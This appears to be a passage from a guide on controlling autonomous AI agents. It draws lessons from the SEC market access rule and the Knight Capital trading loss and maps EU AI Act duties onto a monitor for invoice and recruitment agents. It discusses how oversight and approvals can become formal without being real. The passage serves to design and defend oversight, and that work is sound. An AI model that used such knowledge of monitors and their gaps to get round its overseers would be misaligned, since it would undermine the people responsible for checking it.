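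Financial regulators dealt with fast, autonomous software before AI agents existed. US stockbrokers use an identifier to trade on an exchange, and by 2009 many let customers' programs trade under theirs. Some of these orders reached the exchange without any check by the broker, a practice known as "naked" access. By one estimate, naked access made up 38% of average daily trading in US shares.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended this practice with rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. In the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which contains the rule and the reasons for it, the Commission calculated what a faulty program could do in two minutes. At 1,000 orders a second, with an average of 300 shares at $20, it would place

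$$120 \times 1{,}000 \times 300 \times \$20 = \$720 \text{ million}$$

of orders before anyone noticed. A person who watches a screen can't prevent that, so the rule requires automatic controls that reject bad orders before they reach the exchange. Its main parts have close counterparts for the invoice agent:

| The rule requires the broker to | Counterpart for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Reject orders that would exceed credit or capital limits, counted in total | One daily limit shared by the agent and its sub-agents |
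| Reject orders with an implausible price or size, and apparent duplicates | A limit per payment, and no invoice number paid twice |
| Restrict the trading systems to approved people and accounts | A separate login for the agent |
| Send trade reports to surveillance staff immediately | Bank confirmations that go to somebody outside the agent team |
| Keep the controls under its direct and exclusive control | A policy that neither the agent team nor a customer can loosen |
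| Review the controls every year and have the chief executive certify them | None in the monitor |

Exclusive control resembles Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be tamperproof, but it applies to organisations as well as programs. Before the rule, some brokers relied on customers' assurances that suitable checks were in place. Now a broker may hand over only certain regulatory checks, and only by written contract with a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the final customer better. The broker that hands them over remains responsible for the whole system.

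The last row adds review and certification, which a monitor can't provide. At least once a year, the broker must review whether its controls work and document the review. The chief executive must then certify that the controls comply with the rule. This gives the chief executive a reason to ask about the controls before an accident. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, asks firms how they use tests of the controls to support this certification. It also asks, in *Market Access Rule*, whether software automatically reverses temporary increases in a credit limit. An increase left in place poses the same danger as an exception that nobody removes.

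The SEC estimated that the rule would cost 1,375 brokers $114.4 million initially, or about $83,000 each, and nearly as much every year afterwards. Some firms objected that the extra delay would make their trading programs useless, and that small brokers would lose business to large ones. The SEC accepted that competition might suffer but considered protecting the markets more important. A company with one invoice agent might weigh these differently, because the agent's mistakes mostly cost the company its own money.

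### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a year after brokers had to start complying with the rule, Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through a fault in its order router, the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out how it happened:

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the router's servers.
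2. In 2005, programmers moved the counter that told Power Peg when it had filled an order. Nobody tested Power Peg again.
3. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the switch for Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no second person checked the work.
4. On 1 August, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg. Without its counter, it kept sending orders for customers whose orders Knight had already filled.

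In 45 minutes, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Staff then removed the new code from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly, which made the problem worse by activating Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight had controls that checked orders before they entered the router. The 212 orders were legitimate, and the fault multiplied them after those checks. The SEC found that Knight needed a control immediately before orders reached the market, such as one that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. This is the log comparison described earlier, done fast enough to stop the next order. The invoice agent has the same weakness if its payment service can repeat a request that the monitor approved only once.

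Another part of Knight's software had detected that the customers' orders were complete, but it didn't pass this information to the router. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit that no automatic control enforced. Knight's main tool for monitoring risk showed positions only after the trades had been made, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. It produced no alerts and didn't show the limits, so the person watching had to remember them.

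The technical faults and the conduct of the organisation appear side by side in the Commission's findings. Knight had violated the rule because it lacked controls that could stop orders, and also because of how people had managed the controls it had:

- The written description of the controls was incomplete. At first it omitted a trading group that produced a large share of the firm's orders.
- The reviews listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.
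- After a $7.5 million loss in October 2011, caused by test data left in a live system, Knight fixed that particular problem without asking whether other systems could send bad orders.
- Staff had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.
- The chief executive had certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls complied.

The chief executive had overlooked the wording and believed that he was certifying compliance. The Commission accepted this explanation but still treated the certificate as a violation. A company could make the same mistake by certifying only that it has a monitor for its agents. It would be more useful to certify that the monitor covers the bank account, that somebody has tested it with forbidden payments, and that its limits are the ones the finance director approved.

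Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was under 3% of what the accident had already cost, so the loss was probably a stronger warning to other firms. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, and no court tested them. The rule didn't prevent the kind of accident it was meant to prevent, although Knight hadn't followed it. The case supports combining automatic checks with personal responsibility, but we can't tell from one case how many accidents this avoids.

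### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, as Kaptein and colleagues reported in March of that year, but an amendment has since postponed them. According to the trade association Leaseurope, the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, and the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the amendment, attributes difficulties with the Act partly to late technical standards and to delays in setting up national supervision.

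The National Law Review's list of stand-alone high-risk systems includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An agent that pays suppliers for paper is probably not high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants would be, and the company might use the same monitor for it. The Act distinguishes the *provider*, who develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under their own name, from the *deployer*, who uses it at work. A company that builds an agent for its own use can be both.

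The table takes the duties from Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 of the Act as adopted in 2024.

| Duty | What a monitor can supply | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| The system records events automatically throughout its life | Requests, decisions, refusals and policy versions | Events before the action, such as how the model ranked the applicants |
| Providers and deployers keep the logs under their control for at least six months | Protected storage | A longer period if disputes may arise later |
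| People can oversee the system, override it and stop it | A stop control and a display of the exact action | People who understand the system's limits and don't rely on it too readily |
| The deployer assigns oversight to competent people with the necessary authority | A list of who approved what | Training, time and permission to say no |
| The deployer follows the provider's instructions and watches how the system performs | Enforcement of instructions that a machine can evaluate | Noticing harm from permitted actions |
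| An employer tells workers before it uses the system on them | Nothing | Telling them |

Keeping receipts for six months would not be enough if an auditor asks about a decision after a year. But receipts for job applications contain personal data, so the company has to justify keeping them longer.

The monitor's log is also of limited use for showing whether decisions were fair. Each action, such as inviting one applicant or rejecting another, may be permitted, and unequal treatment appears only when someone compares many decisions. The log allows that comparison if it links each decision to the application behind it. The comparison may also require sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnic origin. The European Union's amendment extends to deployers a legal basis for processing such data to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases where this is strictly necessary.

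The amendment relaxes a duty relevant to human oversight. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge. The change matters less for the recruitment agent than for the invoice agent, because the Act separately requires competent overseers for high-risk systems.

A monitor could appear to fulfil the duty of human oversight more easily than any other duty. A receipt can show that a named person approved an action at 15:02, but not whether that person read the application. Kaptein and colleagues treat approval as a step in the agent's path that can itself go wrong. They also point out that the path may contain a violation before the approval request reaches anyone. If the agent used an applicant's medical history to compile a shortlist, approving the final email doesn't correct that.

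US guidance on identifying and authorising agents is less settled. NIST's draft concept paper on the subject imposes no duties, so a company can't satisfy a legal requirement merely by following it.

### Reporting an incident and answering for it

Some duties under the AI Act begin only after a serious incident. Article 26 requires a deployer that identifies one to immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Article 73 requires the provider to report it to the authorities, in most cases within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Serious incidents include serious harm to health or property and breaches of the laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination by the recruitment agent could qualify.

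A monitor can record when the agent first took the action, who received an alert and what the system did next. A person still has to understand the alert, judge whether the incident is serious and contact the authorities. In roughly the hour and a half before the market opened on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about Power Peg. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. OpenAI staff did investigate an alert about the package service in June 2026, but the responders advised that the test could continue.

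A company should decide in advance who reads the monitor's alerts, who can disconnect the agent and who calls the regulator. It should also record when each person learned of the problem, because a reporting deadline may depend on that. The monitor's timestamps alone are not enough, since a log entry on Monday doesn't prove that anyone knew of the incident that day. If nobody did, the company may have to explain why.

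Liability, or who has to pay for the harm, also depends on facts outside the log. An agent can sign a receipt, but it has no money and can't appear in court. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for false information from its website's chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision concerned a small claim and doesn't bind other courts. The market access rule similarly makes a broker responsible for all trading under its identifier, whoever wrote the program.

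Within that responsibility, a good record can help divide the loss. If the receipt for a misdirected payment shows the correct account and the bank statement shows another, the company has evidence against its payment provider. If both show the wrong account, whoever changed the supplier register may be at fault. For the €12,000 machine, the record would point to the clerk's approval and to version 2 of the rules. The auditor would still have to ask why the clerk believed the agent, and why the finance director let version 2 require only one signature.
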